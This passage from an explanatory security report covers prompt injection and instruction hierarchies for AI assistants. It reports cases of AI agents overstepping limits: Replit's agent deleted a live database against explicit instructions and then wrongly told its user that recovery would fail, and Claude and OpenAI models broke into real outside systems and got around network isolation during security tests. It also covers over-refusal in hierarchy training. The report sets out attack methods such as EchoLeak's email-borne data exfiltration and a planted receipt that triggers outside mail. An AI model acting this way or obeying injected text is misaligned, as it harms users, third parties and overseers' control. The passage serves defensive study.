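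An injected instruction can also arrive in a report from another agent. Suppose the mail assistant has a second agent read attachments. If an attachment redirects that agent, its report may contain the stranger's request, and the mail assistant receives the request from a part of its own system. Chu points out that trust between agents can spread a compromise from one of them through a whole network. The second agent may well be authorised to report what it found, but this gives the stranger no authority over what the assistant does next.

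### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the best-documented indirect injections in a commercial product. Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their organisation, including mail, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending a single email. Ravia (2025) gives their account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

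Information crossed two boundaries. First, when an employee asked Copilot about a topic that matched the outsider's email, Copilot's search component put the email into the same context as internal material. Copilot followed the instructions in the email and included internal data in its answer, as part of the address of an outside resource. Second, when the employee's software displayed the answer, it automatically fetched the resource, sending the data out with the request.

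Aim Labs calls the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click anything, though someone had to ask Copilot a question. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that the employee would have seen at most something like a broken image, with no mention of the email. They also note that Copilot could not send mail on its own. A developer who looked only at the list of tools would have found no way for data to leave, because it left when Copilot displayed an answer.

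The attack got past four safeguards that Microsoft had in place. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, and a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. A browser policy restricted the sites from which the Copilot page could load images. Copilot also normally cited its sources, which might have drawn attention to a strange email.

None of these safeguards limited which internal data Copilot could use while an outsider's email was in its context. Ravia considers this the central problem and calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to a program with few rights getting a more privileged program to fetch things for it. Security specialists call the more privileged program a confused deputy, and the NCSC's warning about prompt injection applies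 the same idea to language models.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. Less has been published about the fix than about the attack. Reddy and Gujral mention reports of an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications, and of changes that strip certain links and images from incoming content. The option would address the first crossing, but Copilot might then miss a client's email that the employee needs.

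Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" but considered the attack automatable (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft also reported no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a real product had a serious vulnerability, but not that criminals exploited it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone turned prompt injection into actual data theft from a production system. That is too strong if it suggests a theft from a real victim, and the method was less new than the publicity implied. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports an earlier flaw in Copilot itself, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. In that attack, an email also made Copilot collect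 sensitive data from the inbox, but unlike with EchoLeak, the user had to click a link before the data left.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) covers a later information leak through injected instructions in Copilot, with a severity of 7.1. This one did require some action by the user. Microsoft has fixed it, and no exploitation is known. Individual vulnerabilities can be fixed, but a product that reads strangers' mail alongside internal files will probably keep developing new ones.

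### Counting planted instructions on the web

Researchers cannot search private mailboxes for planted instructions, but they can search the public web, and several groups did so in 2026. Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

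The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, since a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and kept those that functioned as instructions to a machine. This left 15,387 instructions, about half of the matches, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

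Only the Common Crawl data can show how common planted instructions are, because the researchers had searched the other two sources specifically for suspicious phrases. It contained 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. Of the pages for which the researchers could find an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had a planted instruction then.

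Well over half of the 15,387 instructions were meant to disrupt the system reading them, typically by making it produce nonsense. Around 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from automated reuse, and 3,100 to expose bots, for example by getting any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. One instruction could have several purposes. Some 87% of the instructions were in places a human visitor would not see, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

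Some of these may not be attacks. A notice that forbids using a page for training expresses the publisher's wishes about its own text, and a system can respect it without acting against its user. Unit 42's report begins with a note asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. That note is also an instruction to a machine in untrusted content, but it is meant to prevent harm.

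Google published a similar study in April 2026. Its researchers also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then used Gemini to classify each match by intent and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts at search-engine optimisation, efforts to keep AI agents away and a small number of malicious instructions, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base.

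Security vendors, which sell protection against the threat, describe it as more serious. Unit 42 reports that attackers are actively using 22 techniques for building and hiding planted instructions. Its main example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", found in December 2025. The advertisement's page contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real review system. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another vendor, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text intended to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

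A third vendor, Forcepoint, saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse of templates but no evidence of coordination. People copying a popular phrase from one another would produce the same pattern.

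All of these studies count the instructions people have planted, not how many have worked, and the counts are too low. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and it cannot record instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. Phrase searches would miss text in images, many instructions in other languages and any wording the searchers had not thought of. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their total as a lower bound for explicit, text-based instructions.

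The last gap may be the most important. A scan for known phrases finds attacks in which someone states that they are giving a machine new orders. The stranger's email contains no such statement, so this kind of scan would probably miss it even if the email were on a public web page.

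## Instruction hierarchies: training a model to rank its sources

A model that cannot reliably tell instructions from data may still learn which sources' instructions take priority. Since 2024, developers have ranked the sources of text in a model's context and trained the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. Such a ranking is usually called an instruction hierarchy.

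### The original proposal

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full rights. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposes doing the same for text. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and, last, tool results such as web pages.

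The model can't disregard every lower-level instruction, because the application exists to do what users ask. Wallace and colleagues therefore call a lower-level instruction aligned if it fits the rules and goals of the higher levels, and misaligned if it doesn't. If the system message tells a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request that it speak Spanish is aligned. An order to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned because it works against the seller. A request to explain the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid mechanics is also misaligned because it is unrelated to selling cars, even though it doesn't contradict the system message. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can, and refuse only if it can't proceed otherwise.

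To make aligned training examples, the researchers had a model write composite requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split them into smaller instructions, such as "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "write 20 lines". They placed these instructions at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For most misaligned examples, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. In the web-browsing examples, a second model inserted instructions into search results, and the correct answer was the same as without them.

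In training, the researchers also counted every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, a simplification that matters for the mail assistant. Their own definition allows exceptions. If a user asks about a game, for example, a sports site's invitation to click a link for the score fits the request. They described the simplification as part of the current version and said later work could refine it.

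The trained model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are dated. Training improved its resistance to system message extraction by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without training the model on it helped much less. On most tests the trained model followed harmless instructions almost as often as before, but it did worse on harmless questions about its system message and on permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks.

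### Levels in the published rules

OpenAI has since expanded the ranking. The 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec has five levels of authority, plus a category with no authority. The table applies them to the mail assistant.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Never help anyone build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Apply extra rules for users below a certain age |
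| Developer | Whoever built the application | Help only with correspondence |
| User | The person using it | Summarise today's mail |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message | The stranger's request for the contract |

Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one. Guidelines rank below user instructions so that people can change the model's manner without special permission. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user's request to be roasted generally outranks the default against abuse.

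A higher-level instruction can give authority to text that otherwise has none. For example, the employee might write, "Do what Anna asks in her message," which would give Anna's requests authority. When the source of an instruction is unclear, for instance because a user has pasted in a long text without quotation marks, OpenAI wants the model to ask before it does anything with serious consequences.

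OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec more than once. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 groups its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old text. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the October 2025 version acknowledged that models in use did not yet fully match it.

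*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published for its Claude models, sets a looser rule. It lists three kinds of principals: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals that build on its models) and users. Claude should usually trust them in roughly that order, but the ranking is "not a strict hierarchy". Users keep some protections that operators cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust.

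Documents, search results and tool results are outside this ranking, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but it should take into account that the email contains them. If the mail assistant worked this way, its summary would mention the stranger's request and leave the decision to the employee.

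Anthropic also deals with text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the operator. Unless the source is verified, Claude should give the text no more authority than it would give the user. If the text is a request for more caution, however, Claude can comply without knowing who wrote it, because it would do the same for a user.

### When nothing conflicts

In its simplest form, the rule is that a model should follow the higher instruction if two conflict and follow both if they don't. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, state it formally for the order system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that would satisfy the instructions of role i. Starting from the top, the model narrows the set:

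Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that set is not empty

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A lower role can thus restrict the response further but can never undo a restriction from above. (Taken literally, the formula discards everything a role has asked for if any part of it conflicts. An employee who asked for a summary and a forbidden file in one message would get neither. The researchers' explanation in words drops only the conflicting instruction.)

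Suppose first that the firm's developer has told the mail assistant never to send files outside the firm, and that the system message contains nothing relevant.

1. The developer's instruction removes every response that sends a file outside.
2. The employee's request leaves only responses that summarise today's mail.
3. The stranger's request would be satisfied only by responses that send the contract outside. None of these is left, so the intersection is empty and the model ignores the request.

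If the developer has given no such instruction, the set left after the second step still includes responses that both summarise the mail and send the contract. These also satisfy the stranger, so the intersection is not empty, and under the formula the model should do both. This confirms the earlier objection to giving the stranger even the lowest rank.

If the developer added the missing prohibition, it could stop the employee from sending a contract to a client. Nobody can list in advance everything that strangers might ask for, either.

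The published rules offer better solutions. Wallace and colleagues count an irrelevant instruction as misaligned even if it contradicts nothing. The 2025 Model Spec excludes tool results from the candidate instructions, so the third step never happens. It also bars the model from pursuing goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require, which would rule out sending the contract at the second step. Anthropic's rule that outside instructions are only information has the same effect.

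OpenAI's documents differ on how much authority tool results have. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a post about the work of Guo and colleagues, still lists them as the lowest level of the hierarchy, whereas the Model Spec gives them no authority by default. The difference matters only when a tool result makes a request that doesn't conflict with any other instruction.

Delegation covers tasks that require following outside text, such as installing software, but the assistant must then judge whether that text still serves the user's purpose. In one example from the Model Spec, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, adding instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point this out and ask for confirmation.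 It can't rely on a ranking of sources to detect the problem, because the user has authorised the whole page.

### Training with automatic grading

Developers mostly teach the hierarchy through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Guo and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. If the task itself is hard, a low rating may not reflect how the model handled the conflicting instructions. If another model rates the responses, the model in training can learn to exploit the rater's errors. And a model that refuses everything suspicious will get good ratings without learning to rank its sources.

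The last problem is over-refusal, which makes a system less useful. A mail assistant that has learned to avoid anything involving passwords would refuse to tell an employee the visitors' Wi-Fi password, even though the firm wants everyone to have it.

Guo and colleagues built their dataset, IH-Challenge, to avoid all three, and made its tasks deliberately easy. A high-level message might require the answer to be valid JSON (a common data format) or to contain the word "kiwi", while a lower-level message is designed to make the model break that rule. A short program, written before the conflicting message exists, checks only whether the response satisfies the higher-level rule. One group of tasks guards against over-refusal by counting it as a failure when the model refuses a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as one about a password that the higher-level message describes as not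 confidential.

A second model writes the lower-level messages and revises them based on how the model in training responds, so the conflicts become harder as training proceeds. The researchers also included some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the model would keep its other skills.

They trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in this way. On average over 16 benchmarks, it followed the higher-level instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1%. Many of the benchmarks differed considerably from the training tasks, so what the model learned apparently generalised beyond those tasks. With a safety policy in the system message, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Its score on OpenAI's own fixed set of injections in tool results rose from 44% to 100%. On a public set it rose only from 88% to 91%, and on conflicts between system and developer messages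 it stayed at 86%.

The tasks against over-refusal were necessary. A model trained without them resisted conflicting instructions slightly better (95.7% instead of 94.1%), so a test of resistance alone would have favored it. But its average score on the over-refusal tests was 83.1% instead of 95.0%, and its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

Even the full training lowered some scores. Mathematics and science scores hardly changed, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday work questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

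Training can also weigh some mistakes more heavily than others. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses pairs of better and worse responses to conflicts in a five-level hierarchy. The further apart the conflicting levels are, the more strongly the model has to prefer the better response. Obeying a web page over the provider's safety policy therefore counts as a more serious error than obeying a user over a developer.

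### What independent tests find

OpenAI's average combines very different situations. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, tests two of them separately. In one part, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the other, a tool returns text containing an instruction that the user never gave. This instruction doesn't have to contradict the user's task, so the benchmark includes cases like the stranger's email.

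Of the 2,688 scenarios, 365 contain no conflict and check whether the model can do the task at all. In some scenarios, the model chooses tool calls in a simulated environment that keeps track of what has happened. The researchers tested 32 model configurations five times each, and overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models upheld the system message against the user in 84.6% of cases, but upheld the user's task against a tool result in only 69.6%. A high score on the first part did not guarantee one on the second, which matters more for a mail assistant.

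Results also varied by type of rule. When tool results contained instructions, models were better at withholding information and avoiding unauthorised tool calls than at keeping their answers unaltered. Several models that resisted an unauthorised action still changed the language or facts of their reply because of a tool result. An assistant built on such a model might refuse to send the contract but still leave a complaint out of the summary because another message told it to. In the part with user requests, compliance was lowest for rules about which tools the model may call. A firm that gives its assistant an email tool but forbids its use in the system prompt is therefore relying on the type of rule that users most often get models to break.

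Telling models in the system prompt that tool results are untrusted helped some but not others. All tasks had a single user message, so the scores don't cover long conversations, where the original instructions are further back.

Organisations also have more ranks than a chat template has roles. If a team shares an assistant in a group chat, messages from its manager and from a trainee both arrive under the user label. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the harness attach a numerical privilege to each instruction, with a rule at the top of the prompt that the lower number wins when instructions conflict. The paper's benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the 427 programming tasks, the instructions concern style, such as whether to indent code with two spaces, four spaces or a tab. The researchers assigned the privileges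 at random so that a model could not guess the winner from an instruction's content or position.

The conflicts are undisguised, yet leading models of early 2026 solved only about 40% of the tasks. Accuracy fell as the number of levels grew. It also fell by more than eight points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when the researchers wrote the same ranking in a different number format.

The 40% figure understates how well the models followed the ranking, because a programming task counts as solved only if the code works and satisfies every winning instruction, of which there are six on average. A model that got each of the six right 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right in about 40% of tasks. But the sensitivity to number format is harder to explain away, because a model that had really learned to compare ranks should do equally well however they are written.

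Most conflicts in these tests concern how to do a task, but the stranger's email proposes another task. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goals, which state what to accomplish, from constraints, which limit how to do it. Training sets from OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA covered conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

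To fill the gap, the researchers generated 9,544 puzzle-like examples. In each one, the system message gives an operation to perform on the user's message, and the user's message gives an operation to perform on the system message. For instance, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response is the user's message, unchanged, inside XML tags. A program computes both the right and the wrong response, so no judge is needed. Chen and colleagues compare the higher-priority instruction to a function in a program and the lower-priority one to the function's input.

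They trained two small open models on these examples and measured each model's performance under conflict as a share of its performance without conflict. Averaged over several benchmarks, this share rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Adding the puzzles to part of NVIDIA's training set raised the share by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively, compared with training on that part alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

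The training also helped with tasks very different from the puzzles. In one case, much like the mail example, a user asked for an analysis of a code repository whose introductory file told the reader to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the repository and asked before running the installer. However, the results come from two small models, and Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to their training. In a few categories, models did better when there was a conflict than when there was none, which the researchers regard as a sign that the models were too defensive.

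### When the label is wrong

All of this training teaches a model to trust role labels that it cannot independently check. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hierarchy protects a system only as long as those labels match where each piece of text came from. If the harness puts a stranger's words under the user label, the model gives them the employee's authority, and a better-trained model will obey them more reliably.

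Such mistakes are easy to make because the labels have more than one use. In the 2025 Model Spec, the user role is for input from end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Bolin's account of the Codex harness shows that it puts a description of the current folder under the user label. A harness that summarizes a long history might store the summary under that label too, including anything kept from the stranger's email.

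Wallace and colleagues recommended that developers of summarising tools put the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message. This was better than joining both in one string, but the advice is outdated for a hierarchy where the user has real authority, because the third-party text then gets the user's rank unless the harness also marks it as untrusted. The Model Spec has a separate content type for untrusted text, which has no authority in any message.

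A safer harness would record where each text came from and, when building a new context from older material, give each text no more authority than its least trusted source had. This is a task for ordinary code, and training cannot replace it. Even with correct labels, a model may still infer a text's role from its style, as the experiments with role probes found.

### What a learned preference can guarantee

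Training changes how likely a model is to follow each source. This is useful, especially when mistakes do little harm and nobody is trying to cause them. If two colleagues give conflicting instructions about the format of a report, a model that follows the right one 95% of the time is a good assistant.

An attacker, however, can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI paid people to refine their attempts against the trained GPT-5-Mini. Only 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but with an average of 52 attempts per task, they broke the higher-level rule in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the untrained model. An average benchmark score is also a poor measure of the most damaging failures, since it counts a leaked contract the same as a wrong indentation.

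The hierarchy does not determine which files the employee may see. If the employee asks for the personnel folder and no higher-ranked instruction forbids it, even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will try to fetch it.

The 2025 Model Spec itself suggests recording a task's limits in a structured form, with fields such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform rather than the model can enforce them. For the employee's request, this record might list only the tool for reading mail. The harness could then reject any call to send the contract, whatever text led the model to make it.

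## Excessive agency: how a wrong output becomes damage

If the harness stops the model from sending the contract, it hardly matters whether the model followed the stranger's email or misread the employee's request. OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Each lets a wrong output do more harm than the task can justify. OWASP's August 2026 edition names the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

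### The three causes

A system has excessive functionality if it has tools that its task doesn't require. One example is the mail plugin that can also send messages when the assistant is only meant to summarise them. OWASP also mentions tools that stay available after a trial, and open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command when the application only has to write a file.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. This is true of the mail assistant's file search if it runs through an account that can also open the personnel folder. In OWASP's example, a tool meant for reading a database connects through an account that can also change and delete records. Excessive permissions are harder to notice than an unnecessary tool, because the tool's name and description look right.

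A system has excessive autonomy if it can take serious actions that nobody checks. Suppose the firm does want its assistant to send mail, so the tool and the permission to send are justified. The assistant still has too much autonomy if it can send a signed contract to an outside address before the employee has seen the message.

For the mail plugin, OWASP suggests a remedy for each cause: a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the employee must press "send". Any of these would stop the stranger's request, but the read-only login is more robust than the read-only tool. If someone later added a general-purpose tool, the assistant could use it to send mail through a full-rights login but not through a read-only one.

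### One mistake, three sets of rights

Suppose the firm has two clients called Meyer. The employee asks the assistant to send Meyer the contract, and the model picks the wrong client.

| What the assistant may do | What happens | How the employee can put it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read only | The answer gives the wrong client's address | Notice the error before writing to the client |
| Read and write drafts | A draft to the wrong client waits with the contract attached | Correct the address before sending |
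| Read, write drafts and send | The wrong client receives the contract | Ask the client to delete it, with no way to take it back |

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights unneeded actions by whether someone can undo them and how far their effects reach. Reading or drafting within the user's own account has a weight of 1, a reversible action that affects someone else has 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user has 9, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money has 27. The researchers chose these numbers, so the weights rank harms more than they measure them, but the ranking fits the table. The model makes the same mistake in every row, and only the last row involves an action with the highest weight.

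The first two rows still carry some risk. Data can leak when the software merely displays an answer, as in the EchoLeak case, and a draft protects the firm only if the employee reads it before sending it.

### Going too far without an attacker

Models often do more than a request requires, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools available for each request. Checking an account balance, for example, needs one tool, but a model may also fetch the transaction history and card details. On average, each of the seven models called more tools than necessary, between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many depending on the model.

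Each request came in a precise, a moderately specific and a vague version that required the same tools. Models called almost exactly the tools they needed for precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many as they needed for vague ones. The benchmark is based on a literal reading of requests, and some users might welcome the extra information, but human reviewers judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral.

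Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the costs of two errors. Let θ be the model's estimate of the probability that a tool is needed, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. Calling the tool makes sense if θc⁻ > (1 − θ)c⁺, which is the same as

θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

If a model behaves as though an omission were nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, it will call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, not as a description of what happens inside the model. The same reasoning shows why one threshold can't suit every tool. If sending a contract wrongly is nine times as bad as failing to send it, the model should send it only when the chance that it should be sent is above 90%.

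Ordinary technical failures can lead models to use more powerful tools than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the task. The limited tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. Six of eleven models used a more powerful tool before trying all the limited ones in over 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, usually after trying at least one limited tool. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

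Add-ons can also make an agent do more than the user asked. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. It found that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, did things that a user's task did not permit or require. This total is approximate because the automated method used to identify them makes some errors. In one case, a user asked a time-tracking skill for a chart of the past week, and the skill's instructions also had the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account. Some of the skills' developers may have been malicious and others merely careless, but users' data can leak in both cases.

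### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system should have changed. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it.

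Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. It happened only because the model issued a destructive command against its instructions and an agent doing development work had enough access to the live database for the command to succeed. The freeze evidently did not block the command.

Masad's remedies mostly concerned the agent's access. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and improved its system for restoring data. It also started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code. None of these measures depends on the model following instructions better.

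When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent had also been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds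 into its released products.

The open connection made the incidents possible, but the models used it differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the model could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

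An internal research model tested whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy. It broke into outside accounts but stopped once it realised its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after further experiments. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faults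 the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and for recklessness in pursuing a task.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But a system can't be isolated if its task requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

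These cases are rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, and it considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But newer models still have the problem. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time.

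Models at OpenAI also obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on difficult security exercises in July 2026. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another, but they got around both restrictions, partly through a shared internal service that had internet access. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely in search of solutions to the exercises.

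Excessive permissions explain only part of this incident. The agents were also extremely persistent. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Some agents took greater risks the longer they worked. Others saw what was happening on the message board, called it unethical and declined to join in.

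In a later evaluation, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal system prompt and harness (the software surrounding the model). OpenAI also had monitoring that it had not applied to these tests. It estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

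### Permissions that nobody uses

An agent that works through an employee's account has all of the employee's permissions, including those the employee never uses. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions. Many of the unused permissions belonged to people who did nothing in an application, but even workers who used at least one permission used only 17% of theirs. Both companies sell security products, and the study measured use by people rather than agents, but its figures indicate how much unused access an agent may inherit.

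*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a programming assistant that can connect to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. An older kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can change things, and they work in every repository (code collection) the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools with access to that repository alone.

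Evidence on agents in everyday use is less precise. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that applications built on the Model Context Protocol often used sensitive system resources without good reason. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% of respondents said their AI agents never exceeded their intended permissions, and only 16% were highly confident they could detect agent-specific threats. Many organisations may therefore not know how often their agents exceed their permissions.

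Rights also tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that tool servers request more permissions as they gain features but don't give them up when features disappear. The same can happen within a single task. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure the excess as

CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

where Aₜ is the set of rights available at step t and Pₜ is the set that step needs. The formula counts the unneeded rights at each step and adds them up. Suppose the mail assistant reads a message, drafts a reply, sends it and archives the conversation, and each step needs one right. If the assistant has all four rights throughout, three are unneeded at every step, and the total is 12. If it receives each right when first needed and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If each right expires after its step, the total is 0.

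Yu and colleagues tested a simulated task of this kind with Qwen2 7B, a small, older model. After the agent had sent an approved message, a planted delivery receipt instructed it to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The test was very small, and the researchers had specified in advance which permission each step needed. Still, it shows how an agent can do damage with a permission it no longer needs.

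### When agents delegate

Delegating work to another agent spreads permissions further. The simplest way to connect the mail assistant to the agent that reads its attachments is to let both use the same login, but then the second agent, which only needs to open files, can also send mail. If an attachment misleads that agent, the damage can extend to everything the login allows.

Giving each agent its own login helps only if the tools check who is calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) summarises research which found that tool servers commonly reuse an earlier authorisation regardless of who makes the next request. The attachment agent might then use a permission that the employee gave only to the mail assistant.

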